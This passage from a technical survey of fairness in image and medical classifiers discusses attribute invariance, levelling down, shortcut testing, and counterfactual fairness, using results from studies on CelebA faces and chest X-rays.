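| Risk for a patient without a shadow | 2 percent | 9 percent |

As with a smile score that ignores sex, a single score for everyone with a shadow can't be calibrated by group, so the model also has to use age.

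A model can use age and still have equal error rates across age groups. If its scores are the four correct risks, a doctor who follows up every patient scoring above 40 percent will follow up exactly those with a shadow. This includes 80 percent of the ill patients and 10 percent of the healthy ones in both groups. The model then satisfies equalized odds and calibration by group, even though its scores reveal each patient's age group. Petersen and colleagues argue more generally that developers can equalize error rates without matching the whole distribution of risk scores across groups.

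Invariance can also erase differences in how ill people are. A label such as "ill" covers mild and severe cases, and the mix may differ between groups. Suppose 70 of 100 ill younger patients have a mild case, compared with 30 of 100 ill older patients, and the representation has one code for "mild" and another for "severe". Class-conditional invariance requires both groups to have the same share of each code. If the encoder uses only severity, it can meet this requirement only by making the codes useless, for example by giving everyone the same one. Otherwise it has to treat the age groups differently, for instance by giving 40 severely ill older patients the code for "mild". Those patients would get a lower risk score than equally ill younger ones.

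A similar problem arises if a disease is harder to see in one group, perhaps because breast or fat tissue obscures it. The model should be less confident about that group, but an invariant model must be equally confident about every group. A list of correct diagnoses can also reveal the group, as a list of objects can, because each disease that is more common in one group is a clue.

Petersen and colleagues also stress that invariance depends on the dataset as well as the model. If the disease affected 20 percent of both age groups, 24 percent of each would have the shadow, and the shadow-only representation would satisfy marginal invariance. At a hospital where the prevalences are 10 and 30 percent, the shadow appears in 17 percent of younger and 31 percent of older patients, so the same model is no longer marginally invariant. Class-conditional invariance still holds after this change,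 as Parikh and colleagues proved, because the disease still looks the same in both groups. In their test, a growing difference in prevalence raised the parity gap of a marginally invariant model from 2 to 19 points, while the equalized odds gap of a class-conditional model stayed between 3 and 5. Class-conditional invariance could still fail if the mix of mild and severe cases differed between the groups.

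These objections are about how representations are distributed across groups, not about the equation f(x) = f(x′). A perfect smile detector satisfies that equation even if women smile more than men. The usual worry about encoded attributes is that patients with the same physiology might get different predictions, and Petersen and colleagues think this worry is closer to the equation.

### Testing both kinds in 2026

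Parikh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, tested its argument in 1,800 training runs on five tables of personal data and 60 runs on chest X-rays. The X-ray networks predicted edema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart, with sex as the sensitive attribute. To widen the difference in prevalence between women and men, they deleted half of the positive cases among women. In the test images, 20.5 percent of the women's X-rays and 30.9 percent of the men's then showed edema.

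Because adversarial training had failed to hide sex, the main results come from fair normalizing flows. This method estimates the distribution of the representation in each group and trains the network to bring the distributions together. The table gives results for the X-rays and for a Dutch census, where the task was to predict who had a high-level occupation. The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average score is from the true rate.

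| Task and training | AUC for the task (percent) | AUC for recovering sex (percent) | Parity gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, ordinary | 90 | 77 | 30 | 5 | 22 |
| Dutch census, marginal | 71 | 52 | 1 | 31 | 44 |
| Dutch census, class-conditional | 89 | 68 | 27 | 3 | 23 |
| Edema, ordinary | 84 | 98 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Edema, marginal | 83 | 62 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
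| Edema, class-conditional | 83 | 60 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary | 85 | 98 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Enlarged heart, marginal | 84 | 64 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Enlarged heart, class-conditional | 84 | 62 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

On the census data, marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it lowered AUC by 19 points and made the equalized odds gap six times as large. It also widened the equalized odds gap in three of the other four tables. Class-conditional invariance lowered AUC by at most 3 points on any table and narrowed the equalized odds gap on all but one, which had fewer than 80 test records for one group. None of the 2,040 evaluations on the tables had a total error below the theoretical bound.

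The X-ray results are weaker evidence than the census results for the claim in the paper's subtitle that removing demographic information "can create new bias". In the X-rays, marginal invariance lowered AUC by only about one point and roughly halved the equalized odds gap, but it harmed calibration, increasing the gap for edema from 1 point to 10. The difference in prevalence was much smaller in the X-rays than in the census, which probably explains part of why the results differ. The X-ray networks also hid sex less completely. A probe could still predict it with an AUC above 60 percent, so the networks were only roughly invariant, and complete invariance might have done more harm.

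On the census data, the researchers also tried making only the final scores independent of sex, without changing the representation. This reduced the parity gap just as much and left an AUC of 81 percent instead of 71. A developer with a single decision to make would therefore lose 10 points of AUC unnecessarily by hiding sex from the whole representation.

### Reaching parity by inferring the attribute

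A more direct way to train for demographic parity is to penalise unequal outputs and leave the network free to represent the attribute. In 2022, Lohaus and colleagues used a penalty equal to λ times the squared difference between the two groups' average scores. They used each of nine CelebA attributes, such as Smiling, Young and Male, as the label and each of the others as the protected attribute, which gave 72 pairs. For each pair, they trained networks with 12 values of λ and tested how accurately a linear probe could recover the protected attribute from the last layer.

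In 71 of the 72 pairs, stronger enforcement of parity tended to make the protected attribute easier to recover. The trend was statistically significant in 62 of them. When the label was Attractive and the protected attribute was Male, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 points, to 98 percent.

Lipton and colleagues had proved that the most accurate way to reach parity is to use a separate cutoff for each group. A network trained for both accuracy and parity therefore does better if it infers each person's group, which explains the result.

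To check whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built an explicit imitation of one. It labels a face positive if

f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂ > 0,

where f(x) is an ordinary score for attractiveness, g(x) is a guess at the person's sex, and a₁ and a₂ are constants. The imitation matched the original network's decisions about as well as a retrained copy of that network did. They then replaced each person's g(x) with the typical value for the other sex. For the networks closest to parity, about 30 percent of the decisions changed, compared with roughly 7 percent when they simply retrained a network from a different random start. The results for smile detection were inconclusive. The penalty had only reduced the parity gap from 15 to 10 points, and few decisions changed.

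In the imitation, two people with the same f(x) can get different labels because the software classifies one as a man and the other as a woman, which is disparate treatment. Lohaus and colleagues argue that the law applies to a system's systematic behaviour, so networks that behave like the imitation could also be accused of disparate treatment. They could not show which individuals had been disadvantaged, because retraining also changes some decisions.

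They did not test methods that hide the attribute. They did not expect the last layer of such networks to reveal it, but they left open whether earlier layers would. The example of mild and severe illness suggests that earlier layers might, because the encoder has to distinguish the two ages before it can give a severely ill older patient the same code as a mildly ill younger one. In that case, hiding the attribute at the last layer would only move the unequal treatment to an earlier layer.

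### Levelling down

Dhar and colleagues' method narrowed the gap between men and women in face recognition by making the network worse for both. At a setting that wrongly accepts one in 100,000 pairs of different people, the original network recognised 92.1 percent of matching pairs of men and 90.0 percent of matching pairs of women. After the method hid gender and skin tone, the figures were 87.1 percent for men and 87.4 percent for women, so the gap fell from 2.1 points to 0.3.

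Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. A system levels down when it becomes more equal by producing worse results for every group, or for the group it had served better. Suppose a cancer detector finds 90 percent of tumours in one group and 80 percent in another. If its developers lower the first figure to 80 percent, it will satisfy the criterion of equal detection rates, but it will miss 10 more tumours in every 100 in the first group without finding any more in the second.

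Mittelstadt and colleagues blame levelling down on measuring fairness only by the differences between groups. They object that levelling down harms people arbitrarily, shows a lack of equal concern for them, and wastes an opportunity to help those whom the system had served badly. Their objection applies only to losses that aren't needed to benefit someone else. If an employer has ten jobs to fill, hiring more people from one group means hiring fewer from another. Smile recognition doesn't have this constraint, because recognising a man's smile doesn't stop a classifier from recognising a woman's.

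Levelling down is particularly likely in computer vision. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained CelebA classifiers with penalties for unequal detection rates. As the gap between men and women narrowed, accuracy fell even for the worse-served group. They trace this to the capacity of large networks, which can fit their training pictures almost perfectly. Error rates on those pictures then barely differ between groups, so a fairness penalty computed on the same pictures has almost nothing to correct.

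The difference in error rates appears on new pictures because the network generalises better for one group than for the other. A penalty that interferes with training can still reduce this difference by making the network less accurate. In the extreme case, a network that labels everyone "smiling" satisfies equalized odds. This explanation assumes that the labels are correct. Some of CelebA's are wrong, but a large network can memorise wrong labels too.

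Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group alongside any gap between groups. A narrower gap benefits the worst-served group only if its accuracy has risen. On CelebA, they raised that accuracy by generating extra training images for whichever group the classifier served worst. This was the only approach they tested that helped the disadvantaged groups.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum that every group must reach, which they call "levelling up". A developer could require a smile detector to find at least 93 percent of smiles in each group. If it already found 95 percent of women's smiles and 90 percent of men's, only the men's figure would have to rise. The developer would still need to monitor false alarms, because lowering the cutoff for a smile is an easy way to meet the target but can increase them.

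### When hiding the attribute helps

Parikh and colleagues still see a use for invariance when a model is applied to a new population without labels. Suppose developers have labelled X-rays from one hospital and only unlabelled ones from another. They don't know who is ill at the second hospital, so they can't match the representations of ill patients across the two. They can still match the overall distributions of representations, which may help the model ignore differences between the scanners. This is reasonable if the disease is about equally common at both hospitals. If it isn't, matching them will cause the same error between hospitals that parity causes between groups of patients.

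Partial invariance is also promising. After ordinary training, probes could recover sex from the X-ray representations with an AUC of 98 percent. Reducing this to about 60 percent lowered the networks' diagnostic AUC by only one point, so most of the information about sex was evidently unnecessary for the diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found it beneficial to hide the attribute because their methods removed only part of the information.

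Their results for edema support this. Marginal training at half strength lowered the equalized odds gap from 10.2 points to 1.9, but at nearly full strength the gap was 4.8. A detector with equal error rates should still flag men more often, since more of the men have edema. The class-conditional network, which came close to equal error rates, flagged men about 5 points more often than women. The difference was 15 points with ordinary training, 7 with half-strength marginal training, and only 1 at nearly full strength, which was probably too little. Even at half strength, marginal training raised the calibration gap from 1.3 to 6.2 points.

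### Testing for demographic shortcuts

Training that hides an attribute can also serve as a diagnostic tool. A network may encode age without using it, and even when it does use age, its use of age may be justified. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) aims to find the harmful cases, and defines a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate.

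Researchers added a second output to a diagnostic network and trained it to predict the patient's age. A setting controlled how this training affected the shared representation. Positive values made the representation encode age more strongly, and negative values reversed the adjustments to make it encode age less. The researchers trained five networks at each of 25 settings, then measured how well a probe could predict age from each network and how much the network's error rates varied with age. If the networks that encoded age more strongly were consistently less fair, they concluded that age was acting as a shortcut.

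For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), they found a weak shortcut, with a correlation of 0.22 between age encoding and unfairness. When they dropped patients from the training data until those with effusion were 11.2 years older on average than those without, the correlation rose to 0.67. With data balanced so that the ages matched, the correlation was no longer significant.

The comparison also shows that how well a network encodes age is, by itself, a poor guide to how unfair the network is. Among networks from which a probe could predict age to within about nine years on average, performance varied by 47 percent per decade of age after training on the skewed data, but by only 1.6 percent after training on the balanced data. Balancing the data was a better remedy than hiding age, because it did not reduce diagnostic accuracy, and hiding age only halved the unfairness on the skewed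 data.

In a test on enlarged hearts, Brown and colleagues found that the original network used race as a shortcut. Some of the networks that encoded race less were fairer than the original and just as accurate, which supports partially hiding the attribute.

The method detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. It works only if the training setting changes the encoding over a wide range. Small groups can also make the fairness measurements too noisy to trust.

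Brown and colleagues' skin disease network was much worse at detecting acne in older patients. People with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients, and the network encoded age strongly, so it seemed likely to be using age as a shortcut. But changing how strongly the network encoded age had no significant effect on fairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including too few examples of how a condition looks in some groups and differences in label quality. Hiding age would fix neither, but collecting more pictures of acne in older people might fix the first.

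## The same output had the person been different

A network's earlier layers may treat women and men differently even if nobody can tell a person's sex from its last layer. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues defined fairness for individuals instead of groups. A classifier is counterfactually fair if its output for a person would be the same had that person's sensitive attribute been different. This is a version of f(x) = f(x′) in which x′ is made by changing the attribute and whatever it causes, and leaving everything else as it was.

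### Causal diagrams and the three steps

The rule requires knowing what causes what. A causal diagram records this by drawing an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that wants to predict drivers' accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. The diagram is:

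race → red car ← aggressiveness → accidents

The insurer can see a car's color but not the driver's aggressiveness, which is a background factor. If it charges more for red cars, it will overcharge careful drivers from that group who drive red cars.

Working out what would have happened to a particular driver also requires equations for the size of each effect. Suppose A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, U is aggressiveness, and X measures how much a driver likes red cars, with X = 2A + U. The accident rate is 3U. For a group member with X = 5, the calculation has three steps:

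1. Infer the person's background factors from the evidence. Here U = 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change the attribute but keep the background factors. A becomes 0 and U stays at 3.
3. Recompute everything that follows from the attribute. X becomes 0 + 3 = 3.

A premium of 2X would fall from 10 to 6, so it isn't counterfactually fair. A premium of 3(X − 2A) would stay at 9, because it always equals 3U. The insurer needs to know the driver's race to calculate the fair premium, so deleting race from its records would make the pricing less fair.

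The evidence often leaves some doubt about the background factors, so the general condition compares probabilities. For every output y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the output after setting the attribute to a′ and recomputing its effects. Both sides start from the same facts about the actual person, x and a, so the condition compares two versions of one person. Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker condition on average effects but rejected it because a classifier could meet it by discriminating strongly against half the people and in favour of the other half.

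A classifier is certain to be counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the attribute doesn't affect, directly or indirectly, but such features are scarce. In a 2017 experiment on the records of 21,790 US law students, Kusner and colleagues thought that race and sex affected every available score, so they inferred a background factor, which they called knowledge, and used it to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used everything and 0.894 for one that only left out race and sex. If their causal diagram was right, making the predictor fair increased the error by these differences, but the experiment did not test the diagram.

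### A chest X-ray of the same patient as a man

Someone has to decide what the sensitive attribute affects in a picture, because an image doesn't come with a causal graph of its features. Petersen and colleagues diagrammed some of the ways a patient's birth sex influences a medical image, and asked which of them a disease classifier should be invariant to. In a chest X-ray, birth sex affects the shape of the torso, the size of the organs and how a disease presents.

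Whether a classifier should give an original X-ray and its edited version the same output can depend on what the editor changes. Radiologists commonly call a heart enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest. Suppose a woman's heart is 13.5 cm wide and her chest 26 cm, a ratio of 0.52. If an editor gives her a man's torso, 30 cm wide, and leaves the heart alone, the ratio falls to 0.45. The heart is then no longer enlarged, so a classifier that gave both images the same output would be wrong about one of them. If the editor also widens the heart in proportion, to 15.6 cm, the ratio stays at 0.52 and the same output is correct for both.

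Organ size should therefore change with the torso, but it is hard to know by how much. Part of the woman's heart width may come from disease and part from her build, and the editor would have to separate the two before working out how wide her heart would have been as a man. Separating them is the first of the three steps, and an X-ray alone may not contain enough information to do it.

The presentation of the disease should probably change too. If an illness looks different in men, x′ should show its male form, and a good classifier should recognise both forms. It may still be less confident about one. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) warns that a disease that presents differently in two groups may not be equally predictable in both.

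Sex can also affect whether a patient is ill. A woman with breast cancer would very probably not have it if she were a man. A perfect detector would report cancer in her scan and none in her male counterpart's, so it would fail counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues accepted this consequence when the attribute causes the outcome. They were thinking of loan defaults in a society that makes it harder for some people to find work. It is reasonable to object to a loan prediction that is accurate only because of prejudice, but applying the same rule to a tumour benefits nobody.

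The direction of the causal arrows matters as well. Age makes some lung diseases more likely, but the diseases don't change a person's age. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) compares methods of editing X-rays to add or remove fluid around the lungs. A method that followed the causal arrows changed almost nothing but the lungs. With an undirected method, the patients' ages also differed between the images with fluid and those without. When the researchers trained classifiers on the edited images, those from the undirected method did the least to improve fairness across ages.

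A causal diagram can be wrong even when the image generator built on it improves. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) assumes a diagram in which sex, race, age and disease all affect a chest X-ray. Its altered images did substantially better than earlier ones on three standard checks, but the paper cautions that this alone does not imply causal validity. The altered images can't be compared with real ones, because there is no X-ray of the same patient as a different sex.

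### Permitted and forbidden routes

The cancer example suggests that a fair classifier should ignore some effects of sex and respond to others. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) defined fairness this way in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. Someone first sorts the routes from the attribute to the decision into fair and unfair. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair routes only. The attribute keeps its actual value along the fair routes. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that this definition reduces to ordinary counterfactual fairness if every route is unfair.

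Chiappa and Gillam apply this to the Berkeley admissions. They treat it as fair if sex affects admission through the applicant's choice of department, but a direct effect of sex on the committee's decisions would be unfair.

The same idea can apply to an X-ray. Suppose a program scores the likelihood of fluid around the lungs by adding a measure of haze to a measure of heart strain. Breast tissue adds 3 points of haze that have nothing to do with fluid, so the developers don't allow sex to affect the score through breast tissue. They do allow it to affect the score through heart strain, because a failing heart can cause fluid. A woman with 5 points of haze and 4 of heart strain scores 9. Removing the 3 points from breast tissue lowers her score to 6.

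If the developers had barred both routes and used men as the reference, they would also have had to replace her heart strain with the value she would have had as a man. If that value is 5, her score becomes 7. With a cutoff of 6.5, she would get a follow-up under one rule and not the other. We can't choose between the rules by calculation, because the choice depends on which effects of sex should influence a diagnosis.

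Chiappa and Gillam's correction keeps the 2 points of haze that are specific to this patient. An earlier method, by Nabi and Shpitser, replaced affected measurements with averages, which also removes the unfair effect but discards evidence about whether she is ill.

Deciding which routes are unfair requires moral judgement, even in the Berkeley example. Kusner and colleagues were willing to accept the effect of course choice if applicants controlled that choice, but someone who thinks society steers women away from certain subjects may not be. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that every method for reducing or measuring bias makes assumptions of this kind. In one of its examples, disease is more common among patients of one race because they have less access to healthcare. A diagnostic program should still detect the disease, however unjust its causes, as it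 should detect heart failure in Duffy and colleagues' records. A route should therefore count as unfair only if it would be unfair for the decision to depend on it, not merely because it has an unjust cause.

### If the diagram is wrong

A mistake in the diagram can make an unfair predictor look fair. In the insurance example, fitting accident rates to both race and car preference gives the fair premium 3(X − 2A). If red cars are themselves more dangerous, so that the true accident rate is 3U + X, the same procedure gives 4X − 6A. For the driver with U = 3, the premium is then 14 if they belong to the group and 12 if they don't, so it is no longer counterfactually fair. An insurer still relying on the old diagram would wrongly expect it to be fair.

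Data can expose some of these mistakes. In the original story the group had no more accidents than anyone else, whereas it will have more if red cars are dangerous. But Kusner and colleagues stress that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even data from experiments. A woman whose heart is large for a woman might also have had a large heart for a man if she had been male, or the two sizes might be barely related. Any collection of X-rays fits both possibilities, because it shows each patient as only one sex.

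Simple methods also can't separate the fair route from the unfair one if an unrecorded factor affects both which department students choose and whether they get in. Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (2024), developed a way to train for counterfactual invariance from ordinary data, without edited examples or knowledge of the equations. Their method still assumes that the diagram is known and that the observed values determine the background factors.

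### When invariance implies a group criterion

Group criteria are much easier to check than counterfactual fairness, so it would be useful to know when a counterfactually fair classifier must also satisfy one of them. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that this depends on how the data arose.

A smile changes the picture, and so does the person's sex:

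smile → picture ← sex

Suppose the women in the collection smile more than the men because photo editors preferred pictures of smiling women. An invariant classifier can use only the parts of the picture that sex doesn't affect, such as the corners of the mouth. Among people who are smiling, those parts look the same in both sexes, so the classifier detects smiles at the same rate in each. The same holds for false alarms. Invariance therefore implies equalized odds, but not demographic parity, because a larger share of the women are smiling.

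The picture can also cause the label, as with CelebA's Attractive label, which records an annotator's reaction to a photograph. If such a label correlates with sex because of a hidden common cause, and nobody selected the pictures by sex and label, invariance implies demographic parity.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, went further and gave conditions under which the individual and group criteria are equivalent. They described three situations, each with a different matching criterion:

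- The labels are wrong more often for one group. Women and men might smile equally often while annotators count more of the women's half-smiles. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
- The attribute and the true label both affect who gets into the dataset, as with the photo editors. It is then equivalent to equalized odds.
- The attribute and the other features affect who gets in, as when a bank has records only for the kinds of people who chose to borrow from it. It is then equivalent to calibration, in the weaker sense that a given output is equally reliable in every group.

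To check this, they took census records, gave each person a simulated protected attribute and introduced each bias artificially. The table shows the gaps between groups, in percentage points, for a counterfactually fair predictor.

| Artificial bias | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection by label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
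| Selection by features | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, only the predicted gap almost vanished. A developer who enforced the wrong criterion would therefore push the predictor away from counterfactual fairness.

The equivalence depends on two strong assumptions. One is that no effects happen to cancel out, as they did for the classifier that favoured dark skin indoors and penalised it outdoors. The other is that nothing in the diagram causes the attribute or shares a cause with it. Without such assumptions, a group criterion is at most a necessary condition. Quinzan and colleagues cite a proof by Fawkes and Evans that satisfying criteria of this type places no limit on how much an individual's output could change.

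### Is it just demographic parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that the causal framework adds very little. They reasoned that a counterfactually fair predictor depends only on background factors. If those factors are independent of the attribute, the predictions are too, and every group gets each prediction at the same rate.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, accepts this for the simplest diagrams. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for Berkeley, assuming there are no hidden common causes. Under that assumption, Berkeley's admissions fail counterfactual fairness because the overall admission rates for women and men differed, even if every department treated them alike. Anyone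 who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to prefer the path-specific version.

The dispute is about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter claimed that any predictor with demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. They defined the person's background factor as the predictor's output. Parity makes this output independent of the attribute, so a new predictor that repeats it won't change when the attribute does.

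Silva objects that giving a number a causal name doesn't make it a cause of anything. An example from Hardt and colleagues shows the problem. Their program satisfies parity by finding smiling women accurately and picking the same number of men at random. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction would treat each man's random draw as a lasting trait that he would also have had as a woman. But if a smiling man who lost the draw had been a woman, the program would have labeled him "smiling".

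Silva also gives a counterexample without any random draws. Suppose a program scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. The scores have the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Suppose a woman scores 1. Her score as a man depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores people would get as women and as men. If ρ is 1, she would also score 1 as a man, and the program is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.6, her score as a man would be 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. No experiment can measure ρ, since nobody gets both scores.

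Rosenblatt and Witter had acknowledged that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once somebody specifies the causal model. Their theorem holds for developers who may choose any model they like, but it is little use to anyone who wants the model to describe the world, and Silva seems right that parity and counterfactual fairness are different criteria. Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments are harder to dismiss. Two simple algorithms for parity did better than three published causal ones on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva rightly replies that an algorithm with the wrong causal model doesn't properly test the definition of counterfactual fairness, but developers who use that definition will often have the wrong model.

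### Editing faces to test the link

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the link between counterfactual and group fairness on photographs. They presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 and posted it online in July 2026. They used an image editor called InstructPix2Pix to change the apparent sex of people in photographs from CelebA and from LFW, an older collection of news photographs, with instructions as simple as "turn the woman into a man".

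Five people checked each of 720 edited CelebA faces and 632 edited LFW faces against a list that included facial hair, the jawline, the brow and the hairline. Jung and colleagues kept only the images that at least three of the five approved, which removed 57 percent of the edited women and 80 percent of the edited men from CelebA. The remaining 230 CelebA and 144 LFW images make up two test sets, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. Five other people judged that the edit had changed apparent sex correctly in 96.5 percent of the CelebA images and 98.6 percent of the LFW ones. Hair colour had stayed the same in about 96 percent and smiles in about 94 percent.

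The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. Jung and colleagues measured how often editing the face changed the predicted label, and calculated the equalized odds gap on the unedited test photographs. One training method, counterfactual pairing, adds a penalty of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² to the usual training loss, where f(x) and f(x′) are the network's outputs for a photograph and its edited version. The table compares it with ordinary training, with simply adding edited photographs to the training data, and with two methods discussed below.

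| Training | CelebA: accuracy (percent) | Labels changed (percent) | Equalized odds gap (points) | LFW: accuracy (percent) | Labels changed (percent) | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.9 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Edited pictures added | 95.4 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.3 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.8 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
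| Jung and colleagues' remedy | 93.1 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.3 | 7.94 | 1.88 |
| MFD, edited pictures added | 93.8 | 3.87 | 14.36 | 89.9 | 19.36 | 2.47 |

On CelebA, counterfactual pairing cut the share of faces whose label changed under edits from 10.26 to 2.53 percent, or from about 24 of the 230 faces to about 6. The equalized odds gap rose from 47.10 to 51.01 points. That rise may be due to chance, because the gap after ordinary training had a standard deviation of 5.57 points over four runs. It is safer to conclude that the classifier became far more consistent under edits, but the very large gap between the sexes did not narrow.

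### How every label can stay the same while the rates differ

A classifier can pass the counterfactual test and still have a large equalized odds gap. As an extreme case, take a classifier that labels a face "smiling" if the hair is long and "not smiling" otherwise. Suppose we test it on 100 women and 100 men who are all smiling, and 80 of the women and 20 of the men have long hair. An editor changes each person's jaw, brow and facial hair but not the length of the hair on their head. The classifier gives each edited face the same label as before, so it passes the counterfactual test. Yet it detects 80 percent of the women's smiles and 20 percent of the men's, an equalized odds gap of 60 points.

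Jung and colleagues proved a general version. They divide the picture into a part X_Y that shows the true label, a part X_A that shows the sensitive attribute, and a part X_G that shows some third feature G, such as hair length. G is correlated with the attribute, but the attribute doesn't cause it. For any counterfactually fair classifier,

|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) · max |P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X′_G)|.

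The left side is the gap between the groups among people with the same true label. On the right, the maximum is the largest change in output that altering only the hair can produce, and the sum averages this over the different ways a smile can look. The bound holds because a counterfactually fair classifier ignores X_A, and X_Y has the same distribution in both sexes once the true label is fixed, so only X_G can produce a gap. The right side is 100 points for the classifier that uses only hair, whose actual gap is 60. If a classifier ignores hair, the right side is zero, so equalized odds must hold.

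This is consistent with Anthis and Veitch, who assumed that nothing else causes the attribute or shares a cause with it. Jung and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for tabular data, where sex usually records something fixed at birth, but not for a photograph, where "sex" means visible characteristics such as a beard.

To see whether hair length played this role in CelebA, they lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 photographs. The label changed for 15.27 percent of the pictures after ordinary training and for 20.37 percent after counterfactual pairing. They suggest that a network relies more on other easy clues when it can no longer use the jaw and beard. An artificial dataset, in which they could set the correlation exactly, showed the same pattern. They added two kinds of visual noise to small pictures of objects and animals, one to represent the sensitive attribute and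 the other to represent G. As the two became more strongly correlated, counterfactual pairing still kept the labels consistent, but the group gap grew.

### Learning from a less specialised network

Their remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses the fact that ordinary training had produced a network less dependent on hair. This network acts as a "teacher" for a new one:

1. Run the teacher on a photograph and on its edited version, and average the two representations.
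2. Train the new network to produce that average for both pictures, while also learning the correct labels.
3. Add the counterfactual pairing penalty, to make the two outputs match more closely.

Averaging removes much of the difference between the male and female versions, and copying the teacher discourages the new network from relying on hair. On CelebA, the equalized odds gap fell to 13.23 points, and only 10.85 percent of labels changed when the hair did. However, accuracy fell by 2.4 points, and slightly more labels changed with apparent sex than under counterfactual pairing alone. The CelebA gap also depends on the teacher, and was 34.49 points with one trained by counterfactual pairing.

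The remedy supports the theorem, but it isn't clearly the best method for CelebA. MFD, an earlier technique from some of the same researchers, brings the two groups' representations closer together. With edited pictures added to its training data, it did about as well as the remedy, with a gap of 14.36 points and 3.87 percent of labels changed. The remedy's advantage is clearer for smiles in LFW, where 7.94 percent of labels changed with apparent sex, compared with 19.36 percent for MFD.

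Jung and colleagues also say that methods aimed at groups have a minimal effect on counterfactual fairness. This claim fits the results on LFW better than those on CelebA, where four of the five group methods cut the share of changed labels from 10.26 percent to between 4.6 and 7.7 percent without using edited pictures.

### Should the hair have changed too?

The bad classifier passed its test only because the editor left the hair unchanged. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) argues that an edit should include the downstream effects of the attribute. If the attribute is a set of visible bodily characteristics, hair length isn't one of its effects, since a beard, for example, doesn't make anyone's hair short. But if the attribute is being a man or a woman in a society with customs about hair, it does affect hair length, so the hair should change too. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's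 view, hair partly constitutes the category, which is another reason to change it.

The bad classifier fails badly when the hair changes too. If 80 of the 100 women have long hair and only 20 would have had it as men, at least 60 of their labels change. All 100 would change if the 20 who would have had long hair as men are exactly the women whose hair is short now. Nobody can find out which 20 women these are, for the same reason nobody can measure Silva's ρ.

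Jung and colleagues' test sets don't follow either rule strictly. InstructPix2Pix tended to remove makeup when it made a woman look like a man. The researchers did not regard makeup as a sex characteristic, but they told the annotators to allow for this. Makeup depends on custom at least as much as hair length does. A network trained on such pairs will learn to ignore makeup but not hair because of how InstructPix2Pix edits images, not because of any theory about sex.

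For smile detection, a developer doesn't need to settle the causal question, because neither the jaw nor the hair should affect the output. The developer can change the jaw while keeping the hair, then change the hair on the edited face. If neither step changes the output, the two changes together don't either, whichever diagram is right. This doesn't work for the chest X-ray, because the heart's width is evidence of disease. A test that let the width vary freely would penalize a good classifier for responding to it, so someone has to decide how large the heart would have been had the patient been different.

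## Testing invariance with edited and generated images

An auditor can test whether a smile classifier responds to hair length by giving it two pictures that differ only in the hair and comparing the scores. This requires no access to the classifier's weights or training data. Making the second picture is the difficult part, but generative models, networks that produce new images resembling a training collection, can now do it thousands of times.

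### From latent codes to a sensitivity score

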